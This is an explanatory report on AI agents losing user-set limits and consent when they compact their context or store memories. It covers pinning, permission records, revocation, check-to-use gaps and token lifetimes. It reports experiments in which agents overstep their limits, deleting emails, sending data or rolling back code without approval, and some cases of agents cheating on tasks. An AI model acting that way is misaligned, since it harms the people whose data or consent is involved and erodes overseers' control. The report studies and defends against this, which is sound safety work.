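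Limits are easy to leave out of a summary because they describe what must not happen, when to stop or whose approval is necessary, while people naturally describe progress by what has been done. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, point out that a summary can therefore seem coherent without them. By the time an agent compacts its memory, a limit is also old and often unrelated to the current step.

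Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*: a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the limits, though not correctly. The models in their experiments dropped many constraints even though the summary prompt explicitly instructed them to include those that should persist. An agent can also recover much of what it loses by rereading its files. Maya's agent can reopen the hospital letters, but the condition she set was only in the conversation.

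### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment prompted by Yue's case. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to resume but did not approve any deletion.

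In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary left out the limit on deleting emails in 75 sessions. Losing the limit raised the share of sessions with unapproved deletions from 8% (2 of 25) to 37% (28 of 75).

When the researchers repeated the limit in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. One of their example sessions may explain why some deletions continued. The summary in that session omitted the limit and also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions. Repeating the limit doesn't correct that description, so the agent has two conflicting accounts of its job.

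Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 limits, one at a time, into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the limits. They kept limits more often when the records were short and, in most settings, when the limits came near the end. People usually state their conditions when they assign a task, as Maya did at 10:00, so the conditions come at the beginning.

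Firmer wording helped somewhat. In the tool-use records, one summarizing model kept 9% of plainly worded limits and 24% of limits marked as important and as applying for the rest of the session. In another test, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 limits that programmers had written in real software projects.

### What happens when the rule survives

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Each model then did some routine work and received a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full record in view, but after a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

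Among five of the models, Chen found no violations in the 90 runs where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38% of the 315 runs where it didn't. Some of these runs also contained hostile text, but a separate test without any gave a similar result. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back into the same summary.

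GLM-5.1 did well because it wrote good summaries. It broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model. A company that tests only the model doing the work can therefore miss the problem if another model writes the summaries.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things models often refuse to do anyway, such as deleting a live database. Maya's condition is like a company rule, because sending medical letters to an insurer is normal and the only reason not to do it here is that she hasn't agreed.

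Ying and colleagues tested whether shortening a record is itself harmful. They gave five models the same four tasks with three versions of the record, and ran each version 100 times. The agents never exceeded their authority with the full record or with a summary that kept the limits. They exceeded it in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out. In one task, the agent had to wait for the release owner's approval before returning a company's software to an earlier version. It went ahead every time when the summary omitted that condition.

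The researchers left out the limits on purpose, so the 87% measures what agents do after limits are lost, not how often limits get lost. In a related experiment, agents that had lost their limits did no harm when none of their available tools could exceed those limits. So a narrow credential can contain some of the damage from a bad summary. If the agent's email access only reached the two clinics, it couldn't send Maya's letters to the insurer, no matter what its summary left out.

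### Newer models and real sessions

Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and assembled many of their records from separate conversations. Salle and colleagues used larger models on programming jobs that could last six hours. In one kind of job, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, wrapping it or using the internet. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of these three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

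The losses also accumulated. Across the models, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because the model wrote each summary from the previous one and nothing restored the missing rules. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary was written, so these runs don't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

Compacting earlier and more often barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so here too the problem was hard to see from the scores.

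Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. The users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries lost 6.2% of requests for features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers used a model to judge which instructions had survived, and when they used a second model, the estimated overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

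These summaries did much better than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test, perhaps because stronger models wrote them or because real instructions relate more closely to the work than inserted ones do. Newer models may do better still. But losing a third of the instructions about what to leave alone is a lot for an agent that handles medical records.

### Storing limits outside the summary

Many products preserve the system message when they compact an agent's record. This message is at the start of the record and usually comes from the developer. Chen gave three models the same company rules in different places and measured how much compaction increased violations.

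| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
| User's instruction | 50 percentage points |
| Stored memory | 45 percentage points |
| Tool output | 33 percentage points |

Maya's condition is a user instruction, and Tom's email reaches the agent as tool output, so neither gets the protection that the developer's rules get.

Chen's remedy is pinning, in which the software copies a rule into a separate store that compaction can't change. After each summary, the software inserts the rule again word for word and checks that the new record still contains it. Pinning cut violations to 0% for all seven models, and the pinned rule took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the full record.

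Pinning requires a rule that the software can quote. Maya probably also expects her agent not to send the letters to her employer, but she never said so, so the software has no sentence to pin.

The software also has to find the limits that users set. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user and add any limit it found to a list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the limits. On questions with one permitted and one forbidden option, the agents chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time. With the summary alone, they chose it about 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

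This extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss anything Tom wrote. If he had agreed at 10:05 on condition that no clinic used his result for research, that condition would have been in an email the agent opened with a tool. An agent that depends on other people's consent needs an extractor that also reads their messages and can distinguish their conditions from the many other instructions in an inbox.

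### When a suggestion becomes a permission

An agent's long-term memory can also contain the opposite error, a permission that nobody gave. Suppose clinic A mentions in an email that most patients let it share their letters with insurers. The agent saves the note "Maya's letters can go to her insurer." When it finds the note at 10:40, the note looks just like a record of something Maya said.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations to study this. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. The user states the claim in one conversation, while in the other it comes from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never confirms it. The agent later gets a task that depends on the claim, and should act on it only if the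 user made it.

The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model recorded at least some unconfirmed claims as if the user had made or approved them. The remaining combination avoided this only by leaving out every such claim. On average, the models left out 74% of the unconfirmed claims, kept 8.2% with their proper status and recorded 17.8% with more authority than they should have had. So the models overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the claims they kept.

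A second test gave agents notes that omitted the source of a claim. The agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4%, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the note reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that classed the claim as authorised by the user, merely reported or unendorsed reduced them to 5.8%, and permitted actions rose slightly. GPT-5.4 mini benefited less than the others and still took the forbidden action in 33% of cases.

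The researchers then ran the whole process from conversation to action, with a model assigning the labels. Labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0%, and the agent completed about 40% of permitted tasks with or without them. The test used only one combination of models, so other systems may not reach zero.

The labels suit an agent that needs only its user's consent. In this benchmark, anything the user says counts as authorised and anything from a tool counts as unendorsed. If Maya typed "Tom's fine with it", her claim would count as authorised, although she can't consent on his behalf. Tom's own email would count as unendorsed. Zhan and colleagues let developers set different policies, and an agent like Maya's would need one that records who agreed and to what.

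### A pinned permission can be withdrawn

Pinning works well for company rules, which seldom change during a task, but Tom's permission lasted only 25 minutes. Suppose the software pins "Tom agrees to the use of his test result" at 10:05. His withdrawal arrives at 10:30 as an ordinary email, and the next summary may leave it out. The software then restores the pinned sentence, so the agent has a clear record that Tom consented but none that he withdrew. Without the pin, the summary might have lost both messages, and the agent would have had a reason to ask.

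An outdated limit does less harm than an outdated permission. If Maya no longer needs to approve each email but the software still has that rule pinned, the agent will ask her unnecessary questions. But the agent could disclose Tom's genetic data without his consent if his permission stays pinned after he withdraws it. To reduce this risk, the software should replace the pinned "Tom agrees" with "Tom withdrew at 10:30" and keep that sentence through every later summary.

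It then has to decide which messages may change a pin. In one of Chen's tests, a tool's output included a false notice that a pinned rule no longer applied, and the agents broke the rule in only 2% of runs. That resistance is useful against false notices, but Tom's genuine withdrawal would also arrive in a tool's output. Chen also tried labeling the pin as something that nothing in the conversation or in tool output could override. On a pinned permission, that label would amount to an instruction to ignore Tom's withdrawal.

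Sun argues that revoking consent should be easier than giving it, so the software could accept a withdrawal on weaker evidence than it requires for a new permission. A false withdrawal would usually waste some of Maya's time, whereas a false permission could expose her letters or Tom's result.

Wang and colleagues define a limit as lasting until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends, but the procedure in their main text only adds limits to the list. None of these experiments tests what happens to a stored permission when the person who gave it changes their mind. Salle and colleagues propose sessions with changing instructions as a harder test for future work.

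## How can an agent tell that a stored permission is out of date?

A pinned sentence such as "Tom agrees to the use of his test result" can remain through every summary, but it lacks a date, a purpose and any indication of where to check whether Tom still agrees.

Ding and colleagues describe a stored item by eight fields, including its scope, source, time and authority, meaning whatever allows it to influence an action. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Of the 435 works in their survey, 72 deal with authority. Those works offer ways to grant and check a permission, but almost no way to withdraw one while the agent is working, let it expire, or establish afterwards whether it was in force when the agent acted. The public documentation of commercial assistants describes controls that often let users view and delete memories but rarely show which permission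 the assistant saved them under.

The survey proposes a rule called authority monotonicity, under which authority may narrow over time but never silently widen again. Under this rule, only a new yes from Tom can restore his permission after 10:30, not a summary, backup or import.

### What a permission record should hold

To apply that rule, the software needs a structured record instead of a sentence. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that rejoin a team after an absence, attaches to each stored item its validity period, the people and roles that may use it, its purpose, a receipt for its source, and links to the items it depends on. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposed consent system for agents that use each other's services, adds a pointer to the previous record so that a new decision never erases an old one.

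Here is a record for Tom's consent that combines these ideas. It assumes that the agent named both clinics when it asked him.

| Field | Tom's consent at 10:05 |
|---|---|
| Who gave it | Tom, about his own data |
| For whom | Maya's agent and the subagents working on her request |
| Acts | Read the result and include it in the file for the clinics |
| Data | One genetic test result |
| Purpose | Maya's second opinion |
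| Recipients | Clinic A and clinic B |
| Start | 10:05, the time of Tom's email |
| End | When Maya has her second opinion, or when Tom withdraws |
| Facts it assumes | The clinics will use the result only to advise Maya |
| What it depends on | Maya's request of 10:00 |
| Where to check | Tom's email thread, and messages from the clinics about his data |
| Status | In force, last checked at 10:05 |

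Each field helps detect a different kind of lapse. If Maya cancels the second opinion at 10:15, Tom's permission no longer has a purpose, even though he hasn't written again. The software can find that permission because the record links it to her request. The assumed facts are the hardest field to fill in, since people seldom list them. The agent can infer some from the conversation, but it should mark them as its own inferences and keep Tom's original email attached so that anyone can compare the two.

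At 10:30 the software changes the status to "withdrawn" but keeps the earlier entry as proof that Tom still consented when the agent sent the file to clinic A. Maya's letters need their own record, and the agent may send the complete file only while both records are in force.

### Two histories with the same permissions today

A list of current permissions isn't enough, even if every entry on it is correct. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an organisation and two agents. Agent 1 manages Agent 2, which is due to export some data.

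| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised whom | The organisation authorised Agent 1, which authorised Agent 2 | The same, but the organisation also authorised Agent 2 directly |
| May Agent 2 export the data now? | Yes | Yes |
| May it do so after the organisation withdraws Agent 1's permission? | No | Yes |

In World A, Agent 2's permission came entirely through Agent 1, so it ends when Agent 1's does. In World B, Agent 2 has a separate permission that remains in force. The summary "Agent 2 may export the data" is accurate in both worlds before the withdrawal, but an agent can't tell from it whether Agent 2 still has permission afterward.

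Similarly, the clinic B subagent is allowed to use Maya's letters because the main agent passed on her permission. If she tells the main agent to stop, the subagent normally has to stop too. But if she also approved the subagent herself, it might be allowed to finish.

Choi and colleagues calculate how much a system has to store to handle such cases correctly. Let N be the number of parties other than the original owner, and r the number of rights, such as reading the letters and sending them. If nobody can withdraw a permission, the system needs to store only whether each party has each right, which takes rN yes-or-no facts.

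Once people can withdraw permissions, the system also has to record who granted each right to whom. Each of the N parties could have received a right from the owner or from any of the other N − 1 parties, so each has N possible grantors. For r rights, the memory needed therefore grows on the order of rN². With ten parties and three rights, the system has to store 300 yes-or-no facts instead of 30.

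Every encoding must grow this way if the system is always to decide correctly. To prove this, Choi and colleagues arrange the parties in a chain in which each one authorises the next. An extra grant that skips ahead in the chain does not change who may act today, but it can determine who may act once other grants are removed. With ten parties there are 45 possible extra grants, so 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different histories produce the same current permissions.

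The danger is that a summary keeps the outcome and drops the grants behind it. Storing them takes little space, since 300 yes-or-no facts take up about as much as 38 letters of text. Designers can reduce the growth in storage to the order of rN log N by letting each party receive a right from only one grantor. But this rules out World B, in which Agent 2 has a second source of permission to fall back on.

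### Can models keep track of this themselves?

Choi and colleagues built a test from pairs of such histories. The two histories in each pair have the same current permissions, later withdrawal and question, but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

Four freely downloadable models (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4) each received 16 pairs. When they had only an extract of at most 256 tokens from the events, three got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When the same extract came with a trusted decision to allow or deny the action, each model got 15 or 16 right. With a decoy lookup that contained no information about the permissions, every model got zero pairs right.

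The trusted decision was the answer itself, so the improvement shows that models can follow a decision, not that they can work one out. The low scores don't prove poor reasoning either. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each of 32 pairs were identical although the correct answers differed, so getting both right required answering the same extract inconsistently. GPT-5.6 got none of those pairs right from the extracts and 30 right from the full histories.

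In another experiment, Qwen and Gemma kept the record themselves. They updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived, then answered a question about what would follow from one more withdrawal. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 61. When the software gave them an exact record, which would have fit within the same token limit, Qwen got 94 right and Gemma got 88.

Some of the models' memories were unusable, for example because they included a grant but left out the earlier grant it depended on. In other cases the memory was good enough, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Gemma's memories of expiry dates passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The histories were artificial and there were few models, so the exact figures mean little for other agents. The results are still a good reason to let ordinary software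 keep the record and give the model the current status.

### Withdrawals, and lapses that nobody announces

Software can keep a record up to date only if it can identify the events that affect that record. Xiong and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit invalidation. In explicit invalidation, the change is linked to the stored item, as when the item is withdrawn or replaced, or its end date passes. In implicit invalidation, an event changes something the item depends on, but nobody mentions the item. For instance, if a team changes its destination, a saved train recommendation becomes useless even though no message refers to the train.

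Tom withdrew his permission explicitly. Maya's permission would lapse implicitly if she had approved clinic B because it was independent and her hospital then bought it, since the announcement of the sale wouldn't mention her. Some messages fall between the two. If Tom wrote "I'd rather keep my health out of family matters from now on", most people would understand that he no longer wanted to share his result, but a program that looked for the word "withdraw" would miss it.

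Explicit withdrawals mainly require good bookkeeping, but implicit lapses require judgment about what an event means. TRACE divides that judgment into two steps. A model first scans recent events for any that might affect a stored item, erring on the side of including too many. It then examines each flagged pair of event and item separately and decides whether the item can still be used for the present task. In Maya's case, the scan could match news of the sale to her record if the record listed clinic B's independence as an assumed fact, but not if it said only "Clinic B is fine."

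Maya needs an agent that rejects outdated permissions but keeps valid ones, because an agent that forgot every permission would have to ask her and Tom for everything again. In one of their tests, Xiong and colleagues had an agent discard everything it had stored whenever it resumed work. It rejected all the outdated information but kept none of the valid information. TRACE kept between 92.6% and 98.3% of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected at least 98.4% of the outdated information.

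### How well do agents recognise outdated information?

The two most detailed benchmarks, STALE and StaleBench, test facts and preferences much more than permissions. They show whether an agent can recognize that stored information is out of date, which it also needs to do for permissions, but not whether it would refrain from sending a file it no longer has permission to send.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 everyday scenarios in which a user tells an assistant something and later mentions an event that makes it outdated, without saying that it is outdated. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. Unrelated conversations surround the two messages, and the whole history can run to 150,000 tokens.

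Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the old information for granted and requests a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day". The last is an ordinary request for help with this week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. Its results varied greatly with the type of question and the type of change:

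| Type of question | The new event concerns the same fact (a user from Seattle sets up utilities in Portland) | The new event affects a different fact (a broken leg rules out cycling) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old information for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for help that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

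The questions with a false premise are the most worrying for permissions, because principals often rely on what they last heard. Maya may not know that Tom has changed his mind, so at 10:31 she could easily write, "Since Tom's happy to share his result, send it to clinic B as well." A model might do what she says even if it would correctly answer "no" when she asked whether Tom still agreed.

Most of the failures happened after the system had found the new information. LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases. Earlier, when the new information arrived, LightMem had found the outdated memory 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of the outdated entries it found as needing an update.

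Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype, CUPMEM, that decides what to do with old memories as soon as new information arrives. It can keep an old memory, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It handled about three-quarters of the false premises but only 32% to 43% of the ordinary requests for help, which make up most of what agents receive.

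The "unknown" status would suit permissions well. If Tom sends an ambiguous message, the software can mark his permission as "unknown" instead of having to choose between "in force" and "withdrawn". This stops the agent from relying on the permission until someone has asked him.

Xiong and colleagues later ran TRACE on the harder half of STALE, in which the new event affects a different fact. It scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, 54.4% with a DeepSeek model and 52.3% with a Qwen model. Only part of the highest score is due to TRACE, since another method reached 70.3% with the same Gemini model. On a smaller set of scenarios, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, more than twice as many as simpler methods. CUPMEM was more accurate there (80.6% against 58.9%) but used about two million tokens per case. When the changes were explicit, TRACE had no consistent advantage, so an agent shouldn't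 need this much reasoning to deal with a clear withdrawal.

### When the old and new versions are both in memory

Even after an explicit change, an agent may use the old version if it has stored both. Murshed (2026) studied this in *StaleBench* with 892 public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Agents commonly search their notes for text that resembles the question, but "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" are equally similar to a question about Sagan's current team. On the 468 facts that Murshed set aside for testing, a standard search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

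Moving the newest of the closest matches to the top raised the share of searches whose first result was current to 92.5%. But the five notes given to the model still included old versions, and the contradiction led to wrong answers. One small model's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9% after this change. It rose to 95.7% when each note also showed its year. Removing outdated versions from the store worked about as well, provided the software could tell which notes concerned the same fact.

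That condition is hard to meet when notes refer to the same person in different ways. A method that matched full names put the current version first for 97.2% of the facts, but this fell to 16.9% when later notes used short forms such as "M. Ebrard". Maya's agent might store "Maya's brother agreed" and then receive a withdrawal signed "T." If the permission record has its own identifier and lists Tom's address, the software can link the withdrawal to that record without guessing from names.

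Murshed also tested several existing memory systems on 150 of the facts. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. When the search used them, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. An agent could make the same mistake with Tom if it recorded his withdrawal but didn't check that record before acting.

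A method called ERASE scored highest, at 98.0%. It has a model rewrite or delete related old notes whenever new information arrives. With a smaller model, ERASE also deleted facts unrelated to the new information. Murshed warns against overwriting when the history matters, and it does matter for permissions.

StaleBench leaves out retractions, so it contains nothing quite like Tom's message. It also assumes that the latest statement is the true one. That works for sports teams, but a later message from Maya can't override Tom's withdrawal.

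Dates can mislead a model too. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen models the current location of a meeting, Room B, along with an old note that named Room A. The largest model always ignored the note in its plain form, but always followed it when the researchers made it look more recent and more plausible. Dating the note just one day later than the current information sharply increased errors.

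An agent can create this problem itself by writing a summary at 10:35 that still contains "Tom agrees", because the summary is then newer than Tom's withdrawal. So the record has to show when Tom wrote his message, not when the agent last copied it. All four models did almost perfectly when the software had resolved the conflict before they saw it. Much larger models may make this mistake less often, but resolving the conflict first should help them too.

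### Expiry dates, notices, queries and triggers

An agent can learn that a permission has ended in several ways, and each has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A permission that has lasted too long, even if no message gets through | A withdrawal before the date |
| Notice sent to the agent | A withdrawal, within seconds if delivery works | A lost notice, or a change that nobody reports |
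| Query before acting | Anything the source knows at that moment | A change the source hasn't heard of, or one made just after the query |
| Trigger | A change in the task, such as a new recipient | A change of mind that leaves the task the same |

An expiry date is the only one of these that still works when all communication fails. Ding and colleagues describe a refinement in which a subagent's authority lapses unless it receives a regular signal from its parent agent, so it can't continue for long after someone shuts the parent down. Another design limits the number of actions instead of the time, because a fast agent can do a lot in five minutes. If Tom's permission had covered only one disclosure, the agent would have used it up at 10:20 and needed a new one for clinic B.

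Notices are faster, but an agent that hasn't received one can't tell whether Tom still agrees or his message got stuck between the main agent and a subagent. One remedy is for the main agent to require a confirmation from each subagent and treat the permission as unknown until it arrives.

A query solves this problem if the agent checks the right place. Tom sent an email, so a query to Maya's settings page at 10:31 would find nothing wrong. The record therefore needs a field for where to check. The agent may also fail to make the query. In Santos-Grueiro's shop tasks, the small Qwen model never made it, so it did not detect the withdrawal. The software can avoid this by making the query itself just before the agent acts.

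Triggers work differently, because they respond to events in the task instead of looking for a message from Tom. Anumati has three of them. Kadaboina designed it for the terms under which one agent uses another's service, so Maya's agent might use it with clinic B's booking agent. Before the first request, Maya's agent would read every clause of the clinic's terms and record whether it understood and accepted each one. Three kinds of change then make that record stale and block further use until the agent has decided again:

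| Trigger | What changes in Anumati | An example for Maya's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The service publishes new terms | Clinic B starts sharing files with a research partner |
| Capability | The agent gets a different model, tools or settings | The company switches to a new model during the task |
| Principal | The agent starts acting for someone else | Maya hands the task over to her daughter |

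Anumati detects a capability change by computing a fingerprint from the agent's model name, tools and settings. Kadaboina includes this trigger because a new model may interpret a clause differently from the model that accepted it. This reasoning applies only partly to Tom, who never agreed to a particular model. A switch doesn't end his consent, but the agent should reread his email instead of relying on the old model's interpretation. If another company runs the new model, though, his data would reach a new recipient, which his consent might not cover.

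A service can choose whether a consent record stays valid until a certain date, until the terms change, until the agent changes, or until either the terms or the agent changes. The agent notices new terms the next time it fetches the service's description. For long tasks, Kadaboina recommends that the service also send notices.

Kadaboina used an automated checker to confirm that, in the design, a change of capability always blocks further use and any stale record eventually leads to a new decision. The check covered a few versions of the terms and two changes of capability, but it did not test whether a model understands the clauses. The service also has to trust the fingerprint the agent reports.

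The insurer's request at 10:40 would set off none of the three triggers, because the terms and the model are the same and the agent still works for Maya. But the purpose and the recipient have changed. Anumati checks purposes by comparing each action with the terms. In a demonstration, it refused a request to combine data for behavioural profiling and allowed one for statistical analysis. Maya's agent needs similar checks on her own permission, so that it asks her again when the purpose, recipient, act or kind of data is new.

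Software can easily detect a new recipient by comparing the address with the list in the record. A new purpose is harder to detect, because the insurer might call its request "a second opinion on the claim", and a program that compared only the words would accept it.

### How likely is it that a permission has lapsed?

An agent should put more effort into checking a permission when the permission is more likely to be out of date, or when acting on an outdated one would do more harm. The numbers in the following example are invented.

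Suppose people like Tom withdraw permission at a constant rate of 0.01 per hour, or once every 100 hours on average. The probability that Tom has not withdrawn permission after t hours is exp(−0.01t), so the probability that the stored permission is out of date is 1 − exp(−0.01t). After 8 hours, this is about 7.7%.

Suppose that disclosing Tom's result after he had withdrawn would do €5,000 worth of harm. The expected harm of sending the file without checking again is €5,000 multiplied by the probability that he has withdrawn.

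| Time since the agent last confirmed the permission | Probability that it is stale | Expected harm of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.03% | €1.70 |
| 30 minutes | 0.5% | €25 |
| 8 hours | 7.7% | €384 |
| 24 hours | 21.3% | €1,067 |

A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. If reading its inbox costs one cent, the agent should do it in every row of the table. A question that takes €5 of Tom's time is worth asking half an hour after he last confirmed, but not two minutes after. The stakes matter just as much. If a mistake would cost only €1, as when the agent reopens a letter that Maya has already shared, the expected harm after 8 hours is about 8 cents, which still justifies reading the inbox but not asking a question.

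Few checks catch every withdrawal. If reading the inbox reveals only 90% of them, it prevents €346 of the €384 of expected harm after 8 hours. The risk also grows with the number of people whose consent is needed. Maya's file needs both her consent and Tom's. If each of them withdraws at the same rate, independently of the other, the probability that at least one has done so within 8 hours is 1 − exp(−0.16), or about 14.8%.

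The formula's weakest assumption is that people withdraw consent at a constant rate. People tend to change their minds for a reason, such as a conversation with a relative or news of a data breach, so an agent that learns of such an event should check again at once, even if it checked recently. The rate also differs between groups. Few participants in the CHRIS study changed their choices in ten years, which suggests a rate far below 0.01 per hour. The formula also counts only withdrawals, so it leaves out the chance that a permission lapses unannounced, such as through the sale of clinic B.

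The agent can use the calculation to decide how hard to look for a withdrawal, but it should respect any withdrawal it finds. Once it has read Tom's message, a low estimate of the harm doesn't justify sending his result.

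## When should a permission be checked, and what should do the checking?

At 10:31, a minute after Tom withdrew his consent, the subagent is about to send Maya's file to clinic B. If it checks his email thread then, it finds the withdrawal. A check at 10:05, when he agreed, or at 10:20, when the agent wrote to clinic A, would have found no withdrawal. A later check is more likely to catch a withdrawal, but even one made immediately before sending can miss it.

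### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose Tom had written almost a minute later:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:30:58 | The subagent checks Tom's thread and finds no withdrawal. |
| 10:30:59 | Tom's withdrawal arrives. |
| 10:31:00 | The mail server sends the file. |

The check was accurate, but the file still went out without Tom's consent. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking more often shortens the gap but can't close it, because something can always change after the last check.

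*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. An agent has approval to merge one version of new code into a project. However often the agent checks that this is still the latest version, someone could upload another after the last check, and the agent's tool may merge that unapproved version instead. GitHub's own interface lets a program name the approved version in the merge request, and GitHub refuses the request if that is no longer the latest version, but the agent's tool had no such option.

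The commit point is the last moment a system can withhold an action. For the merge, that moment occurs inside GitHub, so any check the agent makes comes too early. For Maya's file, it is when the mail server releases the message.

Designers can also place the commit point too early. Santos-Grueiro first treated a withdrawal in Kafka, a system that passes data between programs, as complete once every server had deleted the permission. But a request that had passed its check before the deletion could still write data afterwards. The fix was a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting the withdrawal as complete. A company could make the same mistake by telling Tom it had stopped using his result while an email containing the result was still in the outgoing queue.

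Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments compared several kinds of check. An agent prepared a change to a support ticket, and a separate service held the approval. The approval ended either before or after the last preliminary check. Each combination ran 15 times and gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| What the software checked | Approval ended before the check | Approval ended after the check |
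|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change made | Change made |
| Only whether the ticket had changed | Change made | Change made |
| The ticket and the approval, just before the request | Change stopped | Change made |
| The ticket and the approval, in a separate step before the write | Change stopped | Change made |
| A single-use reservation, which the ticket service used up as it made the change | Change stopped | Change stopped |

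### Checking during use

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu wrote that computer systems usually check a person's rights before granting access, then let the access continue for some time without further checks. Under their alternative, usage control, the system can also decide whether to allow the use while it is going on, either continuously or at intervals. If it keeps checking whether someone has revoked a right, it can end the use immediately. They noted that few systems did this.

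Their model also lets use itself change a right. For example, a right to print a document twice runs out after the second copy.

Park and Sandhu call someone in Tom's position an "identifiee", a person whom the data identifies and who has rights over it, such as a patient in a health record. But their core model covers only decisions about the person using the data, and they leave the relationship between that person and the identifiee for later work.

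Continuous checking suits activities that last, such as playing a film or reading through a database. Sending an email is so quick that there is almost no time to stop it once it starts, so the decision to allow it has to come at the commit point, in the same step as the sending.

### How long a credential keeps working

Agents usually reach online accounts with access tokens, which can keep working after a permission ends. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way for a program to ask the issuing server to cancel a token. Some tokens are references that the service looks up with the issuer at every use, so a cancelled one fails the next time it is used. Other tokens are self-contained, so the service can accept them without contacting the issuer. The service will keep accepting a cancelled token of this kind until it expires, unless the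 issuer has another way to notify the service.

Suppose an agent has a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes and is never rechecked. If consent is withdrawn at a random moment in that hour, the token has 30 minutes left on average. At two actions a minute, the agent can take 60 more actions on average, and 120 at worst. In general, the average number of actions an agent can take after a withdrawal is half the token's lifetime multiplied by the rate of action.

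| Token lifetime | Average time left after a withdrawal | Average number of further actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 |
| 28 hours | 14 hours | 1,680 |

Not all of these actions would depend on the withdrawn permission. But the calculation holds only if the issuer learns of the withdrawal and refuses to renew the token. Otherwise, the agent can keep getting new tokens and the exposure has no limit.

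Microsoft, whose access tokens last an hour by default, tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. The token issuer now notifies services of important events so that they can refuse a token before it expires, which allows tokens to last up to 28 hours. The notice usually arrives almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes, during which an agent that takes two actions a minute could take 30.

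The OpenID Foundation (2025) has published final standards for exchanging such notices between companies' systems. Microsoft is also applying the method to the accounts that programs use (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, 2026).

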